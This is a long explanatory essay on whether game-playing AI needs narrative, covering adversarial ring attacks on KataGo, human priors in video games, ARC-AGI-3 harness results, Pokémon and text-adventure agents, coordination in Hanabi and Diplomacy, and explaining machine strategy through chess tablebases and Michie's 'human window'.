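Networks of this kind do eventually learn about ladders. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a 2023 blog post, describes experiments on Leela Zero, an open-source Go program that copies AlphaGo Zero's design almost exactly. The researchers interfered with different parts of the network to find which ones detect a ladder breaker, the stone in the path that lets the chased group escape. They traced this detection to a small fraction of the network. One map of numbers was overwhelmingly important, and it appeared close to the earliest layer that information from the distant stone could reach.

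### Groups in a ring

The programs trained to beat KataGo exploit a stranger weakness. The attacking program first gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a group of the attacker's own, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo judges the ring safe until it can no longer save it, and the attacker captures all of it.

According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search, a setting in which KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the attack can succeed even when KataGo examines ten million positions per move. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and convincingly beat several programs stronger than any human. *Adversarial policies in Go* also reports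 the same weakness in ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and at least three other programs.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this type to its training games. The table shows how later attacks fared. Each new attacker started from an earlier one and trained further against the improved KataGo or a closely related version.

| KataGo network | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
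|---|---|---|---|
| First one attacked | Original | No search | 100% |
| May 2023 | Original | No search | 5.9% |
| December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |

By May 2023, KataGo had learned to deal with one attack but not with rings in general. It won 1,882 of 2,000 games against that attack, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, which also reports that an attack on the December network succeeded. The last attacker in the table used a larger, oblong ring to beat a network that had also trained on positions from the attack on the December network. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), which reports this final result, notes that people find the shapes inside these rings easy to handle.

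The same researchers tried two further defences. They trained a program through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and it withstood the original attack, but a new variant beat it 90 per cent of the time. They also replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which can directly combine information from distant parts of the board, but it too lost to the original attack. In a discussion of *Beyond the board*, KataGo's developer points out that even the later attacks that look different depend on a ring. The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so they don't show whether the versions people use in 2026 have the same weakness.

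Nobody has established what goes wrong. A commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, an expert Go player who has trained Go networks, suspects that the networks miscount eyes. A network might count a group's eyes by passing a partial total from each stone to the next. This works in a chain with two ends, but in a ring the total can travel all the way round and include the same eye again. The network would then count one eye as two or more and rate the group as safe, because groups with two eyes were almost always safe in the training games, whatever surrounded them. The commenter saw the same misjudgement in four separately trained programs and considers his explanation more likely than not. The transformer's failure suggests that passing information between neighbours is not the whole cause.

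Someone who thinks mastery needs narrative could explain KataGo's failure differently. To capture the ring, the attacker spends move after move surrounding a group that appears safe. A human player would wonder what those moves were for and become suspicious enough to check the ring, but KataGo has no such suspicion. This is a reasonable description of how a person might escape the trap, and it shows how thinking about an opponent's purposes can protect someone whose rules of thumb are unreliable.

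But her suspicion helps only because she can then count the eyes correctly. If she counted them as KataGo seems to, she would check the ring, judge it safe and conclude that her opponent was wasting moves. A reliable count would show her the danger even if she never thought about her opponent. The attacking program is also poor evidence that stories help a player, because it found its trap by playing against KataGo repeatedly.

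The results of retraining suggest the same explanation. Extra training protected KataGo from the rings it had practised on but left it vulnerable to rings of another shape. A network with approximate rules for connected stones could easily behave like that. If KataGo lost because it ignores its opponent's purposes, it is hard to see why the shape of the ring should matter, since the purpose is the same each time. A more direct test would give the network an exact count of every group's eyes and liberties and change nothing else. KataGo's input already marks stones with up to three liberties, but those marks don't help with a large ring that still has many liberties when the attack begins.

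## Games where prior knowledge, language or other people matter

Go suits self-play unusually well because a program can play millions of games quickly, both sides see the whole board, and a win for one of the two players is a loss for the other. Many games lack at least one of these features, and narrative might matter more in them.

### What people already know

A girl who played five games of Go a day from the age of six until she was a professional of 21 would have played about 27,000 games. AlphaGo Zero played about 180 times as many in its three-day run. The girl would also have studied thousands of other people's games, but AlphaGo Zero ran a long search before every move, so counting games probably understates the difference.

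Prior knowledge, rather than the stories Kaminsky had in mind, might explain why people need so few games. An experimenter can measure how much this knowledge matters by redrawing a video game so that the knowledge no longer helps.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, did this with a game of platforms and ladders in which the player takes a key to a door while avoiding spikes and a pink enemy. They told players to finish quickly using the arrow keys, but didn't tell them the goal. A different group of 120 people played each version. The versions below had the same layout and shortest route.

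| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks instead of pictures | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Misleading empty space, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
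| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| No visual clues about objects | 20 | 40 |

The pictures supplied something close to a story. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but when plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of 120 players reached the key first. Players took 2.5 minutes longer on average without the pictures, and another 3.4 minutes when the blocks were hidden among decoys, because they could no longer tell which places were worth visiting. The general idea that distinct objects are worth investigating therefore helped at least as much as knowing what keys and doors are for. Dubey and colleagues did not test players' expectations about what other agents want, the prior knowledge closest to narrative.

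To check whether the altered versions were simply harder to see, the researchers gave similar versions of a smaller game to a program that learns by trial and error and seeks out surprising events. Removing the clues about meanings, objects or uses made no significant difference to the program. It took nearly twice as long only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its network, like AlphaGo Zero's, looks for the same small patterns everywhere.

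Prior knowledge of objects doesn't explain the whole gap between people and programs. On the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 inputs, or just under a minute, while the program needed about four million. At the same rate, the people who spent 20 minutes on the hardest version of the larger game would have made about 60,000 inputs. They had lost nearly every visual clue, yet they needed far fewer inputs than the program had on an easier game. They still knew about gravity and arrow keys, and that games have goals. People may also learn more from each attempt than the program does.

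A story can also make people play worse. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the robot should reach the princess, and went straight to her. This ended the game before they could find the rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Learning by building a theory

If prior knowledge helps people learn games quickly, giving some of it to a program should help the program learn quickly too. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes such a program, called EMPA. It starts with the assumption that a game contains objects of various kinds, some of which may have goals, and that things happen when objects touch. It then has to learn the rules of the particular game.

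Each possible set of rules is a short program that describes how every kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds meet, and how a player wins or loses. With only ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possibilities. EMPA compares them using Bayes' rule:

P(rules | events) ∝ P(events | rules) × P(rules)

EMPA rates a set of rules as more probable if it predicted what happened, and less probable if it was implausible to begin with. It then plans ways to bring together kinds of objects that it hasn't yet seen touch, since those events are the most informative. Once it has a good guess at the rules, it simulates sequences of moves to find one that wins.

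Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple video games. They measured learning efficiency as the share of levels won multiplied by levels won per step. In Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, which unlocks the exit. EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, so its efficiency was at least 1 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. DDQN, a standard program that learns by trial and error, took 250,000 steps to win two levels and never won the other three. If we count only its steps up to the second win, its efficiency was 0.4 × 2/250,000, about 1,600 times lower.

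EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, while DDQN's was more than 100 times lower than people's on 67. EMPA received each game as a list of objects rather than as a picture, so part of the difference comes from perception. But when the researchers replaced its planned exploration with random exploration, it failed badly at games where a player must take several steps in sequence before learning how to win.

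This is strong evidence that knowledge of objects and causes speeds up learning, but weaker evidence that narrative does. EMPA can attribute a goal to a creature, which is part of narrative in the thin sense, but it can treat a creature that always chases the player much as it treats a rolling boulder. The comparisons also don't separate the benefit of knowing about agents from that of knowing about objects.

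### New games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a newer test made up of 135 small games designed to be unfamiliar to everyone. The games come with no instructions or stated goal. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and must experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers, familiar pictures and cultural conventions such as green for "go". They assumed only that players would have a basic knowledge of objects, space and simple physics, and would understand that some things act with intent.

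The Foundation says people can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it at the first attempt. It does not mean that a typical person completes them all. A program's score depends on how many actions it takes. If people typically need 10 actions for a level and the program needs 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25 per cent, for that level.

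When the test came out in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.50 per cent. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the 7.8 per cent that many reports gave for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with 62.7 per cent. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 per cent with a provider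 adapter.

With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96 per cent of levels. So at least some machines no longer need far more experience than people do to learn a new game, if the game is small and has fixed rules.

But these models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including stories and descriptions of games, so their success can't show that a system without human narratives would learn as quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that language models reason well only about subjects their training has covered. It also suggests that developers may have trained models, perhaps by accident, on material resembling its two earlier tests. A learner with no human text, which won a preview competition in 2025, did much worse. It trained a network to predict which actions would change the picture and scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden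 games.

Astra's notes give some idea of what it learned from each game. ARC Prize found that the notes were written in a kind of private algebra that recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in what order. One plan was to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2 and shorten the first to 1. In a separate test that let Astra write and run code, it played a maze game with guards by writing one program for navigation, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. The code only had to predict where the guards would be, although a person might describe the game as an escape story.

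Part of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 seems to have come from its visual format. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five of its public games as closely as possible, using short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40 per cent on the original test, cleared every level of all five without being told the rules. Five games are a small sample, and the public ones are easier, but this suggests that the model could already work out unfamiliar rules when it didn't have to read them off a grid.

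### Games that tell a story

In a text adventure, the player has only the story to work from. For example, the game describes a living room with a large rug. The player types "move rug" and finds a trapdoor. A person who understands the words will guess that she should open it.

Yet a program can do about as well without the words as with them. In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) trained a program on 12 text adventures, including the classic *Zork I*. The program read each description and learned by trial and error which command led to the most points. The researchers then replaced every description and command with a fixed random code, so that sentences differing by a single word had unrelated codes. The program earned an average of 21 per cent of the available points with ordinary text and 25 per cent with codes.

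The program did not master *Zork I* in either form, scoring about 39 of 350 points with words and 36 with codes. At each turn, it received a list of the commands that would work, so it did not have to come up with "move rug" itself. Because it also played the same game over and over, it could memorise which code was worth choosing after another without understanding what either meant.

Words helped when the program had to use what it had learned in another game. Yao and colleagues trained a version that also had to infer each command from the descriptions before and after it. They transferred its way of representing text to *Zork III* and trained it there for 10,000 steps. It scored about 1 point out of 7, compared with about 0.4 for programs trained on *Zork III* alone for ten times as long. A program using codes scored about 0.3, because the codes carried nothing over from the other game.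 The program benefited from learning what words and sentences meant, but the experiment doesn't show that it used anyone's purposes to connect events.

Pokémon Red, a 1996 game for the Game Boy, has more of a plot. A boy leaves home, receives a creature that he trains to fight, beats a series of gym leaders and finally defeats the champion. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a small network that learned to play the early part of the game by trial and error. It earned points for reaching new places, triggering story events, healing its creatures and raising their levels. In February 2025, David Rubinstein and colleagues announced that a network with fewer than ten million adjustable numbers, tiny compared with a language model, had finished the whole game. The network had not learned from text.

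However, such agents get much of the plot from their rewards. The game keeps an internal record of which events have happened, and a designer who gives points for those events is effectively giving the agent an outline of the plot. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) use rewards that follow the opening of the story particularly closely, guiding the agent out of the house, through the town to the tall grass and into the first battle with the boy's rival. Even so, they found that without further safeguards, agents tend to get stuck in loops or keep opening menus.

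These agents don't need to know why any of the events matter. At one point a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player brings him a drink. A person can quickly guess from the guard's thirst what he wants. An agent can still find out by chance that carrying a drink opens the road, if it tries enough things and earns points along the way. A stricter test of whether the game can be learned without its plot would give points only for beating the champion. The agent would then have to discover every earlier step on its own, which might take too long to be practical.

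Language models already know the plot of Pokémon because their training data includes text about it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, which is nearly identical to Pokémon Red, in May 2025, using a harness that an independent engineer had built to help it read the map and find routes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions in passing that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red.

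Knowing the story in advance did not always help. According to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, the model spent many hours of its Pokémon Blue game looking for tea, an item the guard wants in the remake but that doesn't exist in the original. Like the people who went straight to the princess, it relied on a plausible story that was wrong for the game it was playing.

### What self-play guarantees

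Go and chess are two-player zero-sum games, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Let u(x, y) be the first player's average winnings when she uses strategy x and her opponent uses y. Strategies x\* and y\* are in equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only her own. Let v = u(x\*, y\*).

Since y\* is already the opponent's best answer to x\*, any other answer leaves the first player with at least as much:

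u(x\*, y) ≥ v for every y

She can therefore count on v against anyone, including people whose style she has never seen. If a second training run finds a different equilibrium, she can combine her strategy from the first run with the opponent's from the second and still get v. So it doesn't matter that AlphaZero preferred different replies in the Ruy Lopez in different runs, as long as both replies are sound. Self-play needs the right algorithm to reach an equilibrium, and in Go it only gets near one, which is why KataGo can be so strong and still lose to an attack on a ring of its stones.

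The guarantee also covers two-player poker, but the argument that a player can ignore the past does not apply there. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and bets with 90 per cent of her strong hands and 30 per cent of her weak ones. After she bets, the probability that her hand is strong is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75 per cent. If she bets again at the same rates, it rises to 90 per cent. The best decision can therefore depend on the sequence of bets, even when the cards on the table and the amount in the pot are the same.

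Poker players often say that a bluff has to tell a believable story, and in Bruner's terms the game has a landscape of consciousness, since each player knows something the other doesn't. In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It had learned its basic strategy without using hands played by people, by repeatedly calculating how much better each alternative action would have done and choosing the better ones more often.

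Bluffing came out of this arithmetic. If the program had bet only with strong hands, its opponent in training would have learned to fold whenever it bet, so the program did better by sometimes betting the same way with weak hands. Libratus used the betting history as evidence about hidden cards and didn't need an account of what a particular opponent was trying to do. In 2019, the same researchers' program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, where the guarantee no longer applies. So self-play can work well without that guarantee, at least in a game that gives players little reason to cooperate.

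### When players need the same convention

The guarantee no longer holds at all when players have to cooperate and more than one way of doing so works. In one such game, Alice knows which of two boxes contains a prize. She can show Bob a red card or a blue one, and he then opens a box. If he finds the prize, they each get one point.

| | Bob takes red to mean left | Bob takes red to mean right |
|---|---|---|
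| Alice shows red for left | 1 | 0 |
| Alice shows red for right | 0 | 1 |

Both conventions work perfectly, and self-play will settle on one by chance. If we pair Alice from one training run with Bob from another, they will share a convention half the time and always fail the other half. Their average score is 0.5, the same as if Bob ignored the card. More self-play won't help, because each program already gets full marks with its own partner. The rules don't define what red means, so Bob can only find out from Alice or from people who use her convention.

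Hanabi is a card game built around this problem. Each player sees everyone's cards except her own, and the group has to play the cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Players have a limited number of hints, each of which points out all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. A good player asks why her partner gave this hint now, and may conclude that he wants her to play the card at once.

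Hengyuan Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested programs that scored about 24 points with copies of themselves but averaged under 3 with programs from separate training runs. The programs had developed private codes, in which a hint about one colour might mean that the partner should throw a card away. The researchers then shuffled the names of the colours differently for each partner during training, so that codes depending on a particular colour stopped working. Together with another change to the training, this raised the average score with human partners from about 9 to about 16. The programs improved without human games or stories, only by no longer relying on arbitrary choices that a stranger could not guess.

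The computer scientist Micah Carroll and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained programs on a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. Programs trained by self-play worked smoothly with copies of themselves but got in people's way, because they played as if their partner would always make the efficient move. Programs trained alongside a model of human play did better with people.

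Human data wasn't essential there. DJ Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained a cook alongside many self-play programs from different runs, including early versions that still played badly. It learned to adapt to partners with different habits, and it worked better with people than ordinary self-play programs or one trained with a model of human play. In both games, programs did better when they could cope with another player's conventions. A cook that goes round the left side of the counter when its partner goes round the right may be predicting her next few steps, but it doesn't need to understand her actions as a story.

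### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. One player's army can support another's attack, and a player who never gets such help will struggle to advance. In the full game, players negotiate before each turn and are free to lie. In the "no-press" version, they can signal to each other only through their moves.

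Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained a network on more than 150,000 human games and then improved it by self-play. It beat the rule-based programs of the time, but it had started with habits learned from humans. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program entirely by self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but in the seven-player version it settled on a way of playing that was incompatible with that of programs based on human games.

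The method was essentially the same for the two-player and seven-player games. With two players, a sound strategy works against anyone, but with seven, success depends partly on whom the others support and how they interpret a move. As in the coloured-card example, a group can play in more than one way, and a newcomer who has learned a different way does badly.

The next program kept self-play but tied it to human habits. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin and colleagues gave it a goal of roughly this form:

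expected score − λ × (difference from human play)

If λ is zero, the program only maximizes its score, and if λ is very large, it imitates people. Between these extremes, it plays as people usually do unless it finds a sufficiently better move. If Alice and Bob used this rule, even a small λ would lead both of them to the convention that most people use. Two versions of the program, called Diplodocus, learned human conventions from people's moves, without any of the players' explanations, and entered a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Both had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games.

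Narrative understanding is most likely to be needed in the full game of Diplomacy, where players have to make promises, judge whether others are lying and remember who betrayed whom. In November 2022, Bakhtin and a larger team at Meta reported in *Science* on Cicero, which played 40 games against 82 people in an online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game.

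Cicero used the board and recent messages to predict each player's likely moves. It then chose its own moves, again giving weight to how people play, and identified moves to encourage the other player to make. A language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games wrote a message consistent with those planned moves, and other programs filtered out nonsense and obvious blunders. If the reply made a different move more likely, Cicero revised its predictions.

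Cicero chooses its moves partly by attributing a plan to a particular player and revising that attribution in light of what she says, which is narrative in the thin sense. But people put this there, by designing the program this way and by supplying the messages. Cicero's success doesn't show that a program would have to work like this, or that Cicero understood betrayal or trust in Bruner's fuller sense.

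Later evidence suggests that Cicero owed its results mostly to its planning. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed them but was poor at persuading and deceiving them. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model that played the no-press version better than Cicero after training on 1.5 per cent as much data, but players can't negotiate in that version, so the result concerns only moves. A better test would have two copies of Cicero with the same planning ability negotiate with people, and let only one use its inferences about the other players' plans when writing messages.

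## What it would take to explain a machine's strategy

Even if a program can master Go or chess without a narrative, people may still need one to learn from it. Whether they do depends on what they want explained. Someone who asks why a program played a move may want proof that the move is good, an account of what made the program choose it, or help finding such moves herself.

Players prove a claim about a move with lines of play. To prove that a chess move forces mate, for example, you give an answer to every defence. When nobody can calculate to the end of the game, the lines can refute the obvious alternatives but can't prove that the move is best.

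An explanation of why a program chose a move describes the program. AlphaGo played move 37 because its search found that the move led to promising positions, but knowing this would not have helped Lee Sedol reply. A teacher can help a pupil find good moves without knowing anything about a program. Beginners who remember the proverb that the empty triangle is bad play better, even though it proves nothing about any particular position and doesn't describe how a program works.

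In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino imagine a tournament in which a grandmaster may consult a computer. If he is about to blunder, the machine's best reply is enough to show him the mistake. But if he is planning a reasonable move, seeing a stronger one from the machine probably won't change his mind, because he would want reasons he could weigh against his own.

### Faithful explanations and how to test them

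An explanation of a program's move is faithful if it matches what actually produced the move, and merely plausible if it sounds right to people who know the game. Only an experiment can tell the two apart, because even an excellent reason for playing a move may have had no part in the program's choice.

Suppose a commentator says that a program, playing Black, strengthened a stone because White was threatening to capture it in a ladder. We can test this by adding another black stone in the ladder's path, which removes the threat, and running the program again. If the program still strengthens the original stone, the ladder was at most part of the reason. The extra stone also affects the rest of the board, so a careful experimenter would repeat the test with it in several different places.

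A harder test is to predict what the program will do in an unusual case without running it. A challenge posted on an online forum is to learn everything that the best Go program knows, with "mimic Go" as an example. In mimic Go, White answers each of Black's moves on the point directly opposite, across the centre of the board. Black can end the copying by taking the centre point, which has no opposite. Someone who understood a program should be able to say whether and when it would take that point.

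People replying to the challenge disagreed about how much to demand of an explanation. Predicting every move would require playing exactly as the program does, which is harder than playing equally well. A more reasonable standard is to predict the kinds of position in which the program will go wrong. By that standard, few people can have understood KataGo before 2022, when a program designed to attack it, rather than a Go player, exposed its trouble with rings of stones. The suggested explanation that KataGo counts some eyes twice in a ring comes closer to meeting the standard, because it implies that rings of other shapes should fool it too.

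### The argument that nobody can explain such a strategy

Some people doubt that anyone could explain, even in principle, the strategy of a program that has learned only from self-play.

1. The program learned its strategy without human concepts.
2. A strategy learned without human concepts has no counterpart in them.
3. To explain a strategy to people, someone has to express it in human concepts.
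4. Therefore nobody can explain the program's strategy to people.

The first premise is true of AlphaGo Zero and nearly true of KataGo, which received a few hand-made features. The second is false as stated, since probes have found human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network and AlphaGo Zero rediscovered some of the professionals' joseki. It could still be true that part of the strategy has no human counterpart, but then the conclusion would apply only to that part.

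The third premise is ambiguous. If "human concepts" means the ones people have now, the premise is false, because people acquire new ones. Researchers have tried to teach grandmasters concepts extracted from AlphaZero, with some success. In the forum discussion where Fairbairn defended the study of human games, Bill Spight recalled reading about academics who examined an opaque algorithm's answers. They found a formula with only three parameters that gave nearly the same answers. Nobody had produced such good answers before the algorithm did, but people could then find a simple idea behind them. Spight named no study, so this is only an illustration. He expected the same to happen in Go because the programs' superiority seemed to him more strategic than tactical.

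If "human concepts" means any concept that a person could learn, the third premise is much more reasonable, at least for teaching. But the second premise then means that the program's strategy has no counterpart in anything a person could learn, and the fact that the program learned alone gives no reason to believe that.

The argument is also wrong about why programs are hard to understand. A program can use human concepts throughout and still be very hard to understand. Older versions of Stockfish, for example, judged positions by concepts such as king safety, but they examined far too many positions for anyone to follow.

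### Perfect play without learning

Chess tablebases are the best comparison because they involve no learning. Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories built one for king and queen against king and rook, and presented it at a conference in Toronto in 1977. *Human Window on the World* (Michie, 1985) describes how Thompson's program worked backwards through all four million positions and stored what to do in each.

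A common version of the method calculates a distance d for every position, counting each side's moves separately:

- d = 0 if the player to move is checkmated;
- d = 1 + the smallest d she can give her opponent, if she can reach a position that is lost for him;
- d = 1 + the largest d she can give him, if every move leads to a position that is won for him.

The computer starts with the checkmate positions, finds the positions one move away from them, then the positions one move away from those, and continues until it finds no more. The remaining positions are draws. A winning player picks the move that reaches checkmate soonest, and a losing player picks the move that delays it longest.

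Masters knew that a queen normally beats a rook, and they could ordinarily win the ending against any human defender. In Toronto, Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, repeatedly failed to win it against Thompson's table. According to Donald Michie, a pioneer of artificial intelligence in Britain whose account van Emden and Vellino quote, the two masters wanted to ask what ideas lay behind the defence. They could not learn this from Thompson or from the program, which, Michie wrote, "has no conceptual interface."

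Yet nothing about this program was hidden. Anyone could prove that a defence was the longest possible by following the table to the end. The program's choices were equally easy to explain, since it played whichever move the table listed. The masters lacked a way to find such moves, or beat them, without the table. A player can therefore know exactly how a machine works without understanding the game any better.

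The American grandmaster Walter Browne later played the same ending against Thompson's table for a bet. He had 50 moves to win from a position in which perfect play would have taken 31, and he failed. He studied the ending for a couple of weeks, tried again from an equally difficult position, and won the rook on the fiftieth move. He had learned enough to win against perfect defence, though his own play was still far from perfect.

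### The human window

Michie thought the masters struggled because of how the machine stored its knowledge. According to van Emden and Vellino, he believed that a person can use a strategy only if she can both understand it and carry it out, and that the extreme ways of programming an endgame each fail to meet one of these conditions.

| How the program plays the ending | Can a person understand it? | Can a person carry it out? |
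|---|---|---|
| Searches every line to the end, using only the rules | Yes | No, because there are far too many lines |
| Looks up each position in a complete table | No, because the entries give no reasons | Yes, with a large enough book |
| Uses rules that match types of position with moves or intermediate goals | Yes, if the rules are few and clear | Yes, with some calculation |

A printed table for queen against rook would fill 20,000 pages at 200 positions a page, but anyone who can use a telephone directory could play from it. Between pure lookup and pure calculation, a program can trade memory for calculation in many ways. Michie used the term "human window" for the range in which a person can both understand and carry out the program. A small ending such as king and pawn against king is well within this range. A 1977 study's table for that ending had 98,304 entries, while club players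 manage with a few rules about which squares the king has to reach.

Ordinary measures of learning don't cover any of this. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) defined machine learning as a program changing its stored information so that the information becomes more accurate, more extensive, or cheaper or faster to deliver. He then added the aim of making the information intelligible to the user. AlphaGo Zero's training rewarded it for predicting the results of its search and the winner of the game, which served only the earlier aims.

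Michie studied endgames mainly as a way to investigate a practical problem. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a computer in charge of the rollers in a mill and kept human operators to override it. The operators could not understand what the line was doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when the computer was controlling it more accurately than they could. After they learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when they should have. The chess master Danny Kopec and Michie examined such mismatches between machine representations and human concepts in a 1983 report for the European Community. In *The Creative Computer*, Michie and Johnston (1984) warned that systems outside the human window would become impossible to control, and wanted designers to put comprehensibility ahead of economical use of the machinery.

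The operators had different needs from Berliner and Day. A supervisor has to know when the machine is about to go wrong, so her explanation must match how the machine actually chooses its actions. A chess player who wants to win an ending can use any method that works, even if the machine doesn't use it.

### Getting a method out of a table

Since the nineteenth century, players had believed that a knight could hold a draw against two bishops if the defender set up a small stronghold near a corner. Thompson's 1983 table showed that the bishops generally win, if one ignores the rule that allows a player to claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The longest wins take 66 moves. The bishops eventually drive the defender out of the corner, and then there is a long stretch of manoeuvring on the open board that analysts found very hard to summarise.

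John Roycroft, a British expert on endgame composition, worked with Michie's group to see whether a specialist could master this ending with the help of the table. Although he could look up White's best move in any position and studied the winning lines at length, he never learned to win reliably against the table's best defence. One expert's failure doesn't prove that no usable method exists. The grandmaster John Nunn later worked through Thompson's tables for several endings and wrote books explaining what he had found.

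Sadikov and Bratko, two researchers in Ljubljana, tried to get a computer to do some of the condensing. *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases* (2006) proposes a method that automatically divides a chess ending into stages with different objectives. The computer derives a separate formula for scoring positions in each stage, and an ordinary search uses that formula to choose moves. They wanted the computer to play like an expert, who achieves one goal after another reliably but not necessarily as fast as possible.

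Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Sadikov and Bratko extended this work in *Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases* (2010), using the notoriously difficult mate with bishop and knight. White can force mate only in a corner of the bishop's colour, so the defending king heads for one of the other two corners. With perfect play, the mate takes at most 33 moves.

The group's program learned rules from positions in the table. When its rules handled an important position badly, it showed that position to a chess expert, who explained what mattered there in terms a player would use. The program then revised its rules using the explanation and looked for the next difficult case. Experts find it very hard to write down everything they know about an ending, but this one only had to comment on particular positions.

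The result was an ordered list of goals, with delivering mate at the top. Lower goals include shutting the king into a smaller area, blocking its way to the wrong corner, driving it to the edge and bringing the knight closer. A player pursues the highest goal she can achieve with a short calculation. Chess teachers who looked at the instructions considered them useful for teaching.

These instructions are not a faithful account of the table, because the table has no goals. But a program that plays by the list does choose its moves for the reasons on it. Guid and colleagues made a new player that people could understand and checked it against the table. This seems a more promising way to get usable advice from an opaque machine than asking for its own reasons, at least when it has none of the right kind.

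Their explanation also has a rough plot, in which the king runs for a safe corner, White cuts it off, and then White traps it. The expert supplied the purposes and the analysis supplied the stages, but the perfect play came from arithmetic that used neither. A story like this can help a pupil remember the order of the goals, even though no story was used to produce the moves.

Verbal methods can be too vague to check. The mathematician Johan Wästlund, writing about the same mate on boards larger than 8 by 8, found an earlier published solution somewhat difficult to verify. For example, the knight "approaches" in that solution, but a reader who did not yet know the overall plan could not tell where it should go. It was also unclear whether the solution dealt with every defence. A reader might well have found the solution plausible without being able to play from it.

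### Why some strategies may have no short description

To explain when a move is right, someone has to describe the positions in which it is right. One sentence is enough if those positions share a simple feature, such as an enemy king on the edge of the board. Otherwise, the explanation may have to list the positions.

Most conceivable strategies cannot be described in a short book. Suppose a strategy is a table that gives one move for each of four million positions, and each position has two reasonable moves. There are 2^4,000,000 such tables. A short book of about 125,000 characters holds a million bits, and there are fewer than 2^1,000,001 texts of that length or shorter. Such books could therefore describe fewer than one in 2^2,999,999 of the possible tables.

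Real tables are not random, however, so a programmer can describe Thompson's whole table in a page or two by stating the rules of chess and the instructions for working backwards. That description is complete and easy to understand, but nobody could use it at the board. People struggle to find a description that is also quick to apply while still being short and accurate.

Wang (2023) shows that even a short description in the ordinary sense need not help. He trained a neural network on a small random part of the win, loss and draw results in the checkers database of the program Chinook. The network could then predict the database's results with high accuracy, so they must be highly regular. But the network represented this regularity as numbers, so Wang made extracting features that people could understand a separate aim.

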